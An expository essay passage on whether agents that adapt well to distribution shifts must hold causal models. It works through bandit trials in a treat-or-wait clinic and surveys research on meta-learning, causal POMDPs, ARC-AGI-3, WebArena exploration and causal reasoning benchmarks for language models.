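Richens and Everitt reply that adapting without a description of the shift is strictly harder, and they support this with two cases in a footnote. An agent that has low regret without a description would still have low regret with one, because it could ignore the description, so the theorem applies to it. The theorem also applies to an agent that guesses what has changed and acts on its guess, as long as its regret stays within the bound.

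The logic is valid, but it applies only to agents that can keep their regret low without a description. Whether such agents are possible depends on when we start counting regret.

### Deciding without any information

In the treat-or-wait clinic, waiting always gives a reward of 0.5, and treating gives 1 if the patient is inflamed and 0 otherwise. Suppose an agent knows nothing about the shift and treats with probability t. Its average regret per patient is 0.5t if a drug has cleared up all inflammation, and 0.5(1 − t) if everyone is inflamed. The larger of these is smallest when t = 0.5, so the lowest regret the agent can guarantee is 0.25, which it achieves by tossing a coin.

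Something similar happens in every task that the theorem covers. Richens and Everitt prove that, under domain dependence, no single decision is best in every state of the environment. The shifts they consider include interventions that force the environment into any chosen state and mask everything the agent normally observes. If the agent also gets no description of the shift, it will have some regret in at least one of those states, however much it learned in training. To avoid that regret, it needs information from the changed environment, through observation or experiment.

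In the paper's example, a doctor who moves to a new ward can't retrain there by making random decisions and watching the outcomes.

### A learner that runs a trial

Suppose a learner is allowed to experiment. It treats its first 100 patients and averages the payoffs. If the average is above 0.5, it treats everyone from then on, and otherwise it treats nobody. Suppose also that a vaccine has eliminated the bacterium, so only 20% of patients are inflamed and the average payoff from treatment is 0.2. Compared with treating nobody, the trial lowers the total payoff by 100 × (0.5 − 0.2) = 30, or 0.003 per patient over 10,000 patients. The learner stores only one average, with no causal graph and no information about the bacterium.

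As in the vaccine example, the learner's expected regret is at most about 0.01 per patient under any shift that stays in place for all 10,000 patients. Regret is highest when treating has an expected reward slightly above or below 0.5. A hundred patients are then too few to show which option is better, but choosing the wrong one adds little regret. If regret is averaged over the learner's lifetime, the learner satisfies a strict bound across the whole class of shifts.

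Researchers call this strategy explore-then-commit. Garivier, Kaufmann and Lattimore (2016) showed in *On Explore-Then-Commit Strategies* that it is necessarily suboptimal, but it suffices for the argument here. According to *Functional Sequential Treatment Allocation* (2018), its worst-case total regret over n decisions grows at least as fast as n^(2/3), and a suitable version achieves that rate. That version's worst-case regret per decision shrinks in proportion to 1/n^(1/3), so a lifetime 1,000 times as long cuts it to a tenth. The learner has to know n in advance to choose the length of its trial. If the trial is fixed at 100 patients, the worst-case regret per patient does not approach zero as n grows.

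The clinic is also unusually easy to learn about, because the learner has only one thing to find out. If the best choice depended arbitrarily on ten yes-or-no symptoms, running a separate trial for each of the 1,024 combinations would take more than 100,000 patients.

### When regret starts to count

These are the regrets per patient of four agents after the vaccine:

| Agent | First patient | Average over 10,000 patients | After the first 100 |
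|---|---|---|---|
| Knows of the vaccine, has the correct causal model | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Knows of the vaccine, has the arrow backwards, never learns | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Tosses a coin | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Runs a trial on 100 patients | 0.3 | 0.003 | Almost 0 |

The agent with the correct causal model and the agent that runs a trial differ by a wide margin only in the first column. An agent needs causal knowledge in advance to have low regret from its first decision under every shift, but not to have low regret in the long run.

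Both of the other columns correspond to standard ways of scoring learners. Meta-reinforcement learning trains an agent on many environments so that it can learn quickly in a new one. *A Tutorial on Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2023) calls the agent's whole time in one environment a lifetime, and uses K for the number of initial attempts that don't count toward the score. Every mistake counts when K is zero, while a larger K lets the agent take more risks as it explores. *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the same two options, so a claim that an agent adapts well can still refer to either way of scoring.

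An agent that learns to choose well when losses during exploration don't count can be turned into one that does well over its whole lifetime. *Pure Exploration for Multi-Armed Bandit Problems* (2008) does this by alternating single exploratory choices with longer and longer runs of the choice that currently looks best. Exploration takes up a shrinking share of the lifetime, so the average loss it causes per decision tends to zero.

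All of this assumes that the environment stays the same after the shift. If it changed every 1,000 patients and the learner repeated its trial each time, the learner would lose 0.03 per patient to shifts like the vaccine. With a change every 100 patients, it would lose 0.3 per patient, and the trial would be useless. A learner that didn't notice the change would do even worse, because once it has stopped treating, it gets no more information about what treatment would achieve. If an epidemic then raised the inflammation rate to 80%, it would go on waiting and lose 0.3 per patient indefinitely. Causal knowledge that an agent already has is therefore more useful when the environment changes faster.

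### Where the causal information lies

An observer can still use the learner to recover a causal model. Suppose the observer gives each patient the bacterium with probability q and otherwise prevents inflammation, then lets the learner run its trial. The learner's final choice will usually change near the policy oracle's flip point, q = 0.625, and the observer can work back from there as before.

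But this time the observer had to infect patients, whereas the policy oracle needed only a description. Anyone watching the same patients could have counted the inflamed carriers without the learner. Likewise, a thermometer gives the right temperature in every room it is placed in without containing any information about rooms it hasn't been in.

Richens and Everitt make the relevant distinction when they discuss transfer learning. Let D_S be the training data from the original environments, and D_σ the data that the learner gets from the environment changed by shift σ. If an algorithm turns these data into low-regret policies for every shift, then the causal model must be identifiable from

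D_S ∪ {D_σ : σ ∈ Σ}

which means all the training data together with the data from all the changed environments. In the zero-shot setting there are no data from the changed environments, so the training data and the algorithm's assumptions have to determine the model. For the learner in the clinic, D_S is empty and the trials supply everything. The policy oracle covers both, because its definition leaves open what data produced the policy.

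This limits what the footnote establishes. If an agent meets the bound under unknown shifts, its policies across all the changed environments determine a causal model, but the agent may lack that model both when it enters an environment and when it leaves. After its trial in the vaccinated clinic, for example, the learner has an average of about 0.2, which doesn't help it predict the effects of an epidemic.

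### A context window as a fixed policy

A language model in use and the learner in the clinic can both count as fixed policies that map the whole history so far to the next action. The language model's weights usually stay fixed, and only the text in its context window changes. The learner also fits this description because, as *A Tutorial on Meta-Reinforcement Learning* explains, a learning procedure and the policies it produces can together count as one fixed policy. The learner's policy is to treat if there are fewer than 100 payoffs on record or if the first 100 averaged more than 0.5, and otherwise to wait.

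Whether a good decision by this kind of agent is evidence of causal knowledge depends on what is in the history. If a user writes that a vaccine has eliminated the bacterium, the model is in the position of the policy oracle, and its first decision tests its causal knowledge. If the history contains only the results of earlier treatments, a good decision may reflect only those results.

One could also treat the entire map as a single decision. Richens and Everitt note that choosing a policy for a long sequence of actions can count as one decision, with the total reward as its utility. The learner follows the same rule under every shift, so its decision never changes, and an observer who waits for it to change will learn nothing. This is consistent with the theorem, because no rule beats the learner's by more than about 0.01 per patient under any shift. A regret bound of that size therefore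 allows the learner to keep its rule.

### What an agent has to remember

Learning during use does force an agent to store some information. Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026), in *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*, studied agents that nobody tells which environment they are in. Suppose two environments require different actions in the same state, and the right actions there are better than all others by at least g. Suppose also that every good policy reaches this state with probability at least ρ, by time T at the latest. If the agent's regret is at most ε in both environments, the contents of its memory in that state must differ between them by at least

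1 − 2ε/(ργ^T g)

where γ is the discount applied to later rewards. The difference is measured by total variation distance, which is 0 if the two distributions over memory contents are identical and 1 if they never overlap.

In the test environment, a corridor leads to a fork, and in some episodes the "up" and "down" controls are swapped. When agents first reached the fork, a classifier that examined their memory did no better than chance at detecting the swap, because the corridor gives no clue. After the agents had tried one branch and come back, the classifier was right at least 97% of the time for agents with a memory of past steps.

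The formula also gives a minimum regret for an agent that has yet to learn which environment it is in. On the first visit, the memory contents can't differ between the two environments, so any agent must have a regret of at least ργ^T g/2 in one of them. This bound is small here because an agent that takes the wrong branch can turn round.

The agent may need very little memory, since its memory only has to separate environments that call for different actions, as the clinic learner's single average does. To show that the memory also contains the probabilities of what will happen next, Yamin and colleagues have to assume that the agent can predict the value of actions for additional test goals.

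Nayebi's theorem about the robot and the two corridors assumes only low average regret, and it likewise places no requirement on distinctions that the tests leave out.

### How causal knowledge can speed up learning

An agent that knows the clinic's causal model can use a much shorter trial. Suppose it knows that there has been either a vaccine or an epidemic that spread the bacterium to everyone, and considers them equally likely. Its model implies that 20% of patients are inflamed if there was a vaccine and 80% if there was an epidemic, so each uninflamed patient multiplies the odds of a vaccine by four. If the first three patients it treats are uninflamed, the odds of a vaccine are 64 to 1, and the agent can stop treating after losing 0.9 instead of 30.

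Ceriscioli and Mohan (2026), in *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs*, develop this idea for sequences of decisions in which the agent sees only part of the environment's state. (A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is the standard model of such problems.) The agent keeps a joint belief b(s, σ), the probability that the environment is in state s and has undergone shift σ. After it takes action a and observes o′, the new belief is

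b′(s′, σ) ∝ O(s′, o′) Σₛ b(s, σ) P(s′ | s, a; σ)

where O(s′, o′) is 1 if the observation fits the new state and 0 otherwise. The causal model supplies the transition probabilities under each shift, by changing the tables that the shift affects and keeping the others.

Their main theorem is that the best achievable payoff is the maximum of a set of linear functions of this belief. Each function is the expected payoff of a fixed plan, which is linear because it is a weighted average over states and shifts. For one last patient, if b is the probability of an epidemic, treating has an expected payoff of 0.2 + 0.6b and waiting has 0.5, so treating is better when b is above 0.5. Standard planning algorithms for POMDPs rely on this property, so they still work when the shift is unknown. But the method starts from a causal model and a set of possible shifts, so it shows how an agent could use causal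 knowledge, not that a successful agent must have it.

Even a perfect causal model may not reveal which shift has occurred, because, as Ceriscioli and Mohan point out, different shifts can produce the same data. In the clinic, the vaccine brings the inflammation rate down to 20%, and so would a drug that cured 64% of inflammations. The best response is to wait in both cases, so the difference doesn't matter until an outbreak overcomes the vaccine and everyone becomes a carrier. Then 80% of patients are inflamed in the vaccinated clinic, but only 29% in the one using the drug.

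Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed a related conjecture in 2020, that models with the correct causal direction adapt fastest to new data. Le Priol, Bengio and colleagues (2021) tested it in *An Analysis of the Adaptation Speed of Causal Models* for a cause X and an effect Y with K possible values each. The causal model stores P(X) and P(Y | X), and the reversed model stores P(Y) and P(X | Y). Both fit the original data perfectly and then adjust their parameters in small steps as new data arrive.

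How fast these agents adapt depends mainly on how far their models' parameters have to move. If an intervention changes the cause, the causal model has to adjust only the K parameters of P(X), while the reversed model has to adjust all K² + K of its parameters. The squared distance the parameters have to move is then at least K times as large for the reversed model. But if an intervention sets the effect independently of the cause, the causal model has to change every row of P(Y | X), and the reversed model's parameters may have a shorter distance to move.

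Le Priol and colleagues ran simulations with K = 20. When they drew the original probabilities in one common way, the reversed model adapted faster after interventions on the effect. The causal model had a larger lead after interventions on the cause, so it was still ahead on an even mix of the two. When they drew the probabilities in another way, neither model had a consistent advantage after interventions on the effect. Pressure to adapt quickly therefore favours the correct causal direction only for some mixtures of shifts.

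### Mistaking one's own actions for evidence

A trial is informative only if the learner interprets its own actions correctly. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) shows how a model that learns by imitation can get this wrong. Suppose one of two boxes contains a prize, and an expert who knows the right box always opens it. A model trained on records of the expert learns that the opened box always contains the prize. When the model has to choose without the expert's information, it picks a box at random. If it then treats its own choice as if the expert had made it, it becomes certain of finding the prize, although the true chance is one half.

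Let θ be the hidden facts, a the action and o the result. The mistaken update and the correct one are

P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) P(a | θ) P(o | θ, a)

P(θ | do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) P(o | θ, a)

The extra factor in the mistaken update, P(a | θ), is the probability that an expert who knew θ would choose a. The update should include it only when such an expert chose the action, not when the model chose it without knowing θ.

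This mistake can make an agent more confident in a choice that has just failed. In another of their examples, the best of five slot machines pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert plays the best machine 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. Suppose an imitator plays machine 3 and wins nothing. The probability it assigns to machine 3 being the best should fall from 20% to about 8%. If it counts its own choice as evidence, that probability rises to 33%, and it becomes more likely to play machine 3 again. In three sample runs of 20 rounds each, an imitator that made this mistake settled on a wrong machine twice, while one that treated its actions as interventions found the best machine every time.

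A language model can make the same mistake if its earlier guess stays in the context window and it treats that guess as written by someone who knew the answer. Ortega and colleagues expect little harm where observations reveal most of what the expert knew. Training can prevent the mistake if an expert demonstrates what to do in situations the learner itself has reached, but records of past experts generally can't provide such demonstrations. Ordinary reinforcement learning avoids the problem because it treats actions as choices from outside the model, so language models trained heavily with it may be less prone to the mistake.

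The clinic learner avoids this error because it treats its first 100 patients regardless of their condition and counts only the payoffs. If it had averaged the results of a doctor who treated only patients who looked inflamed, its average would have been far too high.

### Mistakes that can't be undone

The learner also has to survive the trial. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, note that most learning algorithms with regret guarantees assume that every mistake is recoverable and essentially try everything. If treating each patient carried a 2% chance of closing the clinic for good, the clinic would have a 13% chance of surviving the 100-patient trial.

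*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) describes an extreme case called "Heaven or Hell". One action leads to permanent paradise and another to permanent disaster, and the agent can't tell which is which without trying one. No learner can guarantee low regret in this case. Some guarantees avoid the difficulty by comparing the learner with the best it could still do after its own errors. By that standard, regret stops growing once a clinic has closed for good, because no later action makes any difference.

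Plaut and colleagues let the learner ask a mentor for help. Each round's payoff is the chance of avoiding catastrophe in that round, and the learner tries to maximise the product of these payoffs. In general, it must either keep asking or almost certainly cause a catastrophe. But if the mentor's policy comes from a class that an algorithm could learn in settings where mistakes are recoverable, the learner's regret and its rate of asking can both approach zero over time.

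Where mistakes are permanent, an agent can keep its lifetime regret low only if it has good information before its first dangerous decision. It can get that information from a mentor instead of a causal model. In an environment that never changes, a list of forbidden actions might be enough. But if a shift can make a safe action dangerous, the agent or its mentor also has to know which shifts do so.

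## How well agents learn the rules of unfamiliar environments during use

The learner in the clinic followed a prewritten trial procedure, but agents can also learn how to experiment. In *Causal Reasoning from Meta-reinforcement Learning*, Dasgupta, Wang and colleagues (2019) gave an agent a new, randomly generated causal network in every episode. For a few steps, the agent could set one variable at a time and observe the others. The experimenters then forced one variable to a low value, and the agent picked a variable and received its value as its reward. To pick well, it had to know which variables the intervention would lower. Agents that chose their own experiments scored higher than agents given random experiments, which suggests that they had learned to choose informative ones.

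Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, trained an agent only to imitate recordings of an expert's experiments. When it could act, it experimented on new causal networks and used the results to pursue a goal. The recordings contained interventions, so this doesn't conflict with the causal hierarchy theorem. DeepMind's AdA, described in *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023), learned by trial and error in a simulated 3D world with hidden rules, such as what two objects turn into when they touch. Given several attempts at each new task, it improved about as quickly as human players did. AdA earned rewards only for reaching the goal, so its progress shows that it learned enough of the rules to get there, but it may not have known what other combinations of objects would do.

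### Tests that ask for the rules themselves

Developmental psychologists study causal learning with a machine that lights up when certain objects, called blickets, are placed on it. GX-Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025) turned this into a text game for language models in *Language Agents Mirror Human Causal Reasoning Biases*. The agent can put objects on the machine, take them off and see whether the machine lights up. It must then identify which objects are blickets, which requires more than finding one combination that turns the machine on.

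In some games any single blicket switches the machine on, and in others several are needed together. The models reliably worked out the first rule but often missed the second, even when the evidence for it was just as strong. Human adults have the same bias, while young children are more open to the second rule.

The bias toward assuming that any blicket works by itself can lead an agent to misread good evidence. Suppose there are four objects and the machine needs A and B together to turn on. An agent that tries each object alone will see the machine stay off four times. If it assumes that any blicket works by itself, it will conclude that there are no blickets and stop. If it also considers that blickets may only work together, it will go on to test pairs and find the answer within six more trials. GX-Chen and colleagues reduced the bias by having the model propose many hypotheses and discard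 those its observations ruled out. Newer models have since replaced the ones they tested, so the bias may be weaker now.

*Can LLM Agents Infer World Models?* (2026) uses a more abstract puzzle, a hidden finite automaton. This simple machine reads a string one letter at a time, moves between a fixed number of internal states, and accepts or rejects the string at the end. For example, a two-state machine can accept exactly the strings with an even number of a's. The agent can check whether the machine accepts a particular string, or propose a complete machine and check whether it is correct. The agent therefore can't succeed just by finding a few accepted strings.

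Models that reason before answering did better than those that don't, but performance dropped sharply as the number of states grew. Classic algorithms for this problem did far better using the same two kinds of question, so the evidence the agents needed was available to them. The agents planned their questions badly, failed to combine the answers, and proposed machines that didn't fit what they had seen.

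In AutumnBench, from *Benchmarking World-Model Learning* (Warrier and colleagues, 2025), an agent first explores one of 43 small grid worlds with no goal or score, and can restart the world at any time. It then has to fill in hidden parts of a scene, plan a route to a goal, or detect that one of the world's rules has changed. Warrier and colleagues tested 517 people, who outperformed the frontier models of the time. People also made more use of restarts, which let them repeat an experiment from the same starting point. Detecting a changed rule is the task closest to the robustness premise, because it tests whether the agent knows a mechanism well enough to recognise when it no longer holds.

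### ARC-AGI-3

*ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes the best-known test of this kind, a set of 135 puzzle games from the ARC Prize Foundation. The player sees a grid of coloured cells and can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody explains the controls, the rules or the goal. Each game has at least six levels, and later levels combine what the player should have learned in earlier ones.

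The score depends on the number of actions, and thinking is free. If a typical successful human player needed h actions to finish a level and the agent needed a, the agent scores

(h/a)²

up to a cap, and nothing if it fails to finish. An agent that takes twice as many actions as the human baseline earns 25% for that level, and one that takes ten times as many earns 1%. Later levels count for more.

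Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept only games that at least two completed. Each game is therefore solvable by some people, but not necessarily by a typical person.

When the benchmark came out in March 2026, no model scored above 0.5%. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports the results the foundation released on December 4. Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest score on the standard setup, and GPT-6.2 Astra, using a "provider adapter", became the first model to reach 100%. The table adds a July score from The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* and September scores from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

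| Date (2026) | Model | Standard setup | With provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |

On the standard setup, a model keeps only the notes it selects to carry forward, while the adapter also preserves its hidden reasoning from one move to the next. GPT-6.2 Astra therefore lost about 30 points because the standard setup discarded its hidden reasoning, not because it was unable to work out the rules. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) gives an example from an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. In one game, no frontier model on the leaderboard had got past the first level, but GPT-5.6 Sol completed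 all six levels once it could keep its reasoning.

An agent can score 100% and still have regret, because the human players who set the baseline also had to discover the rules. In a separate experiment on the 25 public games, an agent completed all 183 levels with 57% as many actions as the human players, so the human baseline is well above the minimum. A player who knew the rules from the start might need even fewer actions than that agent.

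These games are also outside the theorem's class of shifts, because each has new objects, new rules and a new goal. A high score is good evidence that a model can learn an unfamiliar system quickly, but it doesn't show that the model would have low regret if someone described a change to a system it already knew.

Some of the improvement may also come from what models knew before they started playing. The Decoder reports that Claude Opus 5's gain over its predecessor was much smaller on Witness, a private collection of puzzle games, than on ARC-AGI-3. In one Witness game built from common mechanics, Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before making its first move, so it can't have learned them from that game. In another, which combined rules in a less familiar way, it scored below the older model. The creator of Witness thinks this pattern fits training on similar games, although the results can't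 establish what Anthropic trained the model on.

### Winning with the wrong theory

Completing a level doesn't prove that an agent understood it. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 replays and the written reasoning of the two models, which both scored below 0.5%. In one game, Opus 4.7 finished the first level in 37 actions while falsely believing that clicking teleported its character, because acting on that belief happened to work. The second level required the player to push objects and match shapes. Opus 4.7 turned its false belief into a new one, that clicking on a target fills it, and never recovered.

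Opus 4.7 had found actions that worked but hadn't learned what caused what, and its score on the first level couldn't show this. The second level showed the mistake because the true and false theories led to different actions in its layout. Mild shifts likewise failed to show that the clinic agent had a causal arrow backwards.

More recent models write their theories down more precisely. ARC Prize found that GPT-6 Astra represented game mechanics as logical rules and invented its own shorthand for keeping track of the game. *Schema* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) builds this approach into the software around the model. Its agent writes the rules of the game as a computer program, checks the program against every move so far, and uses it to search for a plan. The agent then follows the plan one step at a time, stopping as soon as something unexpected happens. With Claude Fable 5, this raised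 the score on the public games from 58.7% to 99.2%. This is the agent that needed only 57% of the human total. ARC Prize doesn't accept the public games as a measure of progress, because they are easier than the private ones and anyone designing such software can study them in advance.

Zeng and colleagues also removed parts of the system to see which ones mattered, using Claude Opus 4.8 on the ten public games that took people the most actions:

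| Version | Score |
|---|---|
| Complete system | 72.9% |
| No check against past moves | 62.3% |
| No search for plans | 59.2% |
| Rules in prose instead of a program | 58.8% |
| No stopping when a prediction fails | 52.4% |

The largest loss came from ignoring failed predictions. In one level, the player has to refuel at stations that work only once. An agent without the stopping rule assumed they could be reused, continued for 42 actions after its first wrong prediction, returned to an empty station and ran out of energy. The office agents that accepted a false tool description and kept working had a similar weakness.

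Correct rules weren't enough either. In another level, the version that didn't search for plans had a program that reproduced all 252 moves up to that point, but it took 233 actions to finish the level, while the complete system took 65. Like KataGo, it did worse because it used its knowledge poorly.

### Exploring a website before the first task

Websites also have their own rules, so a "Go" button might show search results on one site and open a calendar on another. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Test-Time Adaptation for LLM Agents via Environment Interaction*, let an agent discover such rules before it was given any tasks, an approach they call dynamics grounding. For each site, a language model invented ten characters with different interests, such as a first-time user who wonders what happens if they search for a flight without choosing a date. GPT-4.1 then played each character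 for up to 30 steps. After every step, a model summarised what the action had changed, and another model later removed trivial and repeated rules. The agent then did the real tasks with the remaining rules in its context window.

The agent received no reward while exploring and didn't know what users would ask for, so the rules it collected describe what actions do, whether or not those actions earn a reward. However, the rules are only as reliable as one or two observations of each action allow, and they omit anything the ten characters never tried.

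Chen and colleagues tested this on WebArena, a benchmark of 812 tasks on copies of real kinds of website. These are GPT-4.1's success rates:

| Tasks | Number | Without exploration | After exploration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several sites at once | 48 | 2% | 23% |
| Reddit | 106 | 29% | 42% |
| Map | 109 | 28% | 31% |
| GitLab | 180 | 48% | 45% |
| Shopping | 187 | 37% | 33% |
| Shop administration | 182 | 31% | 27% |

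The rise from 2% to 23% means GPT-4.1 solved about 11 tasks instead of one. Its weights didn't change, so the improvement came from the added text. If the model had already known these rules in a form it could use, reading them should have made little difference. This suggests that GPT-4.1 could plan with a description of how the sites worked but couldn't supply one itself. In the theorem's terms, its regret was large when the environment was unknown and smaller when part of it was known.

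That conclusion needs some caution, because GPT-4o mini, a weaker model, solved 12% of the same tasks without exploration, and exploration didn't help it. GPT-4.1's initial 2% is suspiciously low by comparison, and probably not because it knew less about the sites than GPT-4o mini did. The added rules might have corrected some other problem, such as giving up too early when a task involved two sites. The gain also doesn't show that GPT-4.1 lacked causal knowledge in general, because even a good understanding of causes isn't enough to know in advance what a button on an unfamiliar site does.

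On three of the sites, the rules made GPT-4.1 slightly worse. Chen and colleagues suggest that simple sites work as the model already expects, so the rules lengthen the prompt without adding information. They report that average success rose from 30% to 35%. Weighting their figures by the number of tasks on each site gives a much smaller rise, from 33.8% to 34.6%.

### Learning from one surprise

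An agent can learn how an environment generally works by exploring it. Sometimes the agent also needs to know about a temporary condition it can't see, such as the current pushing a boat. In Balestriero, Varaku and LeCun's *Counterfactual World Models* (2026), an agent uses the result of one action to predict what a different action would have done under the same condition.

A standard world model, μ, predicts the average result of taking action a in state z. Suppose a boat steers left and ends up two metres further downstream than the model predicted. To predict where it would have ended up by steering right, the method takes the model's prediction for steering right and adds the same two metres. In general, if z′ is the observed result of action a, the prediction for another action b is

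ẑ(b) = z′ + μ(z, b) − μ(z, a)

The error in the agent's first prediction already includes the current's effect, and the method applies that effect unchanged to the other action, so the agent never has to work out how strong the current was.

This is a counterfactual question, so it goes beyond the causal model that the robustness premise guarantees. Balestriero and colleagues prove that no amount of ordinary experience can answer it without further assumptions. In their example, two actions each give a result equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. In one world, both actions would give the same result on any given occasion. In another, if the first action would give u, the second would give 1 − u. An agent that tries only one action each time will collect the same data in both worlds. But if it sees a result of 0.9, the other action would have given 0.9 in the first world and 0.1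 in the second.

The extra assumption is that the action and the hidden disturbance act as separate forces, as a boat's engine and the current do. Over a short time step, their combined effect is close to the sum of their separate effects, and halving the step cuts the proven upper bound on the relative error to about a quarter. The assumption fails for a worn motor. Suppose motors of a certain type deliver 80% of the commanded thrust on average, but this one delivers 60%. A command of 10 gives 6 instead of the predicted 8, an error of −2. For a command of 20, the method applies the same correction and predicts 16 − 2 = 14, but the motor delivers only 12.

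Balestriero and colleagues tested the method on simulated physical systems that the model sees only as images. In four of them, ordinary world models explained 38–46% of the variation in what would have happened under another action, and the corrected predictions explained 86–96%. After seeing the result of one attempt, an agent using the method found the action that would have reached its goal in 35–69% of cases. A planner that knew the simulator perfectly but hadn't seen that result succeeded in 14–23%. According to Head Topics' *Counterfactual World Models Enable Zero-Shot Physics Inference for Robots*, two more attempts under the same conditions raised the method's success rate to 51–97%.

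Observing the actual disturbance once therefore helped more than knowing perfectly how disturbances behave on average. Causal knowledge isn't redundant, though, because a planner with both the simulator and the observation could do at least as well as the method. The method's advantage also depends on the disturbance lasting. A simulator can replay exactly the same current, but a real current may change before the boat's second attempt. The method is better suited to a miscalibrated motor, as long as the motor's error doesn't grow with the command.

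### What learning costs

In games where the rules are fixed and mistakes have minor consequences, learning during use can now make up for almost all of an agent's initial ignorance, and the best systems need no more actions than people do. The evidence from websites is much weaker. It comes from older models, and learning during use hardly changed their overall success rate.

Learning can also take many tokens. Exploring one WebArena site took about 7 million, or 35 million for all five sites. The success rates imply that GPT-4.1 solved only about seven more tasks as a result, or one for every 5 million tokens. Exploration would add few tokens per task on a site that an agent uses thousands of times, but it would be hard to justify for a single task, since it could take 300 steps and each task allowed only 30. The agent would also have to explore a site again after a redesign.

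The mistakes an agent makes while learning also matter. Zeng and colleagues tested GPT-6 Astra on 21 text games from DiG-bench, in which players have to discover hidden rules and can lose lives for wrong answers. At medium reasoning effort, the model won 11 games and lost 96 lives with basic software, and won 19 and lost 34 with *Schema*. Better learning methods can cut the number of failures by almost two-thirds, but 34 would still be a lot if each failure damaged a robot or made an irreversible payment. An agent can keep its lifetime regret low despite such losses by making good decisions later, but only knowledge it had before it started could have prevented them.

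## What causal reasoning benchmarks show about language models

An agent can finish a game level with a false theory of how the game works, so researchers also ask language models about causes directly. Their benchmarks mix at least four abilities:

| Ability | Example question | What the language model receives |
|---|---|---|
| Recalling a known cause | Does a town's altitude affect its temperature, or the reverse? | Only the names |
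| Computing from a stated graph | Given these links and probabilities, does the drug help? | A complete causal model |
| Inferring causes from data | A and B each correlate with C but not with each other. Does A directly cause C? | Statistical relations |
| Acting well after a change | A greenhouse's yield has fallen. Which settings will restore it? | A description and perhaps some experiments |

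The robustness premise concerns decisions, so only acting well after a change matches it. A question that states a complete causal model contains everything needed to answer it, so domain dependence fails even if each answer is counted as a decision that scores 1 when right. The same is true of rewritten mathematics problems.

### Recalling known causes

Kıcıman and colleagues (2023) tested language models by asking which of two named variables causes the other. Jin, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Can Large Language Models Infer Causation from Correlation?*, object that such work treats a model as a store of facts, so the results depend heavily on what its training data covered.

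A correct answer shows that the language model has some causal information, but usually only which of two variables causes the other. Decisions tend to depend on the strength of the effect as well. In the treat-or-wait clinic, an agent that knows only that the bacterium causes inflammation can't tell whether to treat a carrier, because it should treat if 80% of carriers are inflamed and wait if 45% are.

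Chi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Causal Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tried to make recall useless by asking about events that happened after the models' training. They collected BBC and Guardian articles from January to April 2024 and used GPT-3.5 Turbo to turn them into questions about causes and effects, with some background from the article. In the hard version, GPT-3.5 Turbo also made up false causes and effects to serve as wrong options. The resulting benchmark is called CausalProbe 2024. These are the scores of the weakest and strongest of the four models tested, in percent, with three earlier benchmarks for comparison:

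| Benchmark | Source of the questions | LLaMA 2 7B | Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|
| COPA | Text from before 2011 | 75.2 | 99.1 |
| e-CARE | Text from before 2020 | 68.4 | 86.1 |
| CausalNet | Text generated by ChatGPT | 67.3 | 93.3 |
| CausalProbe, easy | News from 2024 | 61.6 | 75.8 |
| CausalProbe, hard | The same news | 56.5 | 69.2 |

Chi and colleagues conclude that language models retrieve causal knowledge from their training but can't deduce new causal knowledge as people do. The models score much lower on fresh questions, but freshness can't explain the whole drop. The easy and hard questions come from the same articles, yet Claude 3 Opus scored 6.6 points lower on the hard ones. Three of the four models also did better on CausalNet than on the older e-CARE. A fairly weak model wrote the questions, so faulty questions may account for some of the lost points.

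Another version of CausalProbe has questions with one to four correct options. Claude 3 Opus scored about 85% when answers could omit correct options but not include wrong ones. It therefore missed real causes more often than it accepted false ones.

Chi and colleagues also argue on theoretical grounds that language models learn to predict each word from the words before it, and that the order of words isn't the order of causes. For example, "The school closed because it rained" names the effect first. This shows that word order is a poor guide to causation, but not that a model has to rely on it. Knowing what floods do helps in predicting how a story about a flooded school continues.

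All four models date from 2024 or earlier, so their scores are weak evidence of how current models would perform. A new version of the test would need more recent news articles, because later models may have been trained on these.

### Computing an answer from a stated graph

CLadder, a 2023 benchmark, contains questions about completely described causal systems. Dettki, Wu and Rehder (2026) explain in *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?* that each question gives the base rates and the strength of each link, so it has a single correct numerical answer.

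Here is an invented question of this kind. Half of all cases of an illness are severe. Doctors give a drug to 80% of severe cases and 20% of mild ones. With the drug, 40% of severe cases and 90% of mild cases recover. Without it, 30% and 80% do. Would more patients recover if everyone took the drug than if nobody did?

Comparing treated with untreated patients wrongly makes the drug look harmful, because doctors give it mainly to severe cases. Severe cases make up 80% of treated patients, so 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 50% of treated patients recover. Only 20% of untreated patients are severe cases, so 0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 70% of untreated patients recover.

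The truncated factorisation formula drops the table that determines who gets the drug and keeps the other two tables. Half of the patients are then severe cases whatever the treatment:

P(recovery | do(drug)) = 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.65

P(recovery | do(no drug)) = 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.55

So the drug raises the recovery rate by 10 percentage points, although treated patients recover less often than untreated ones.

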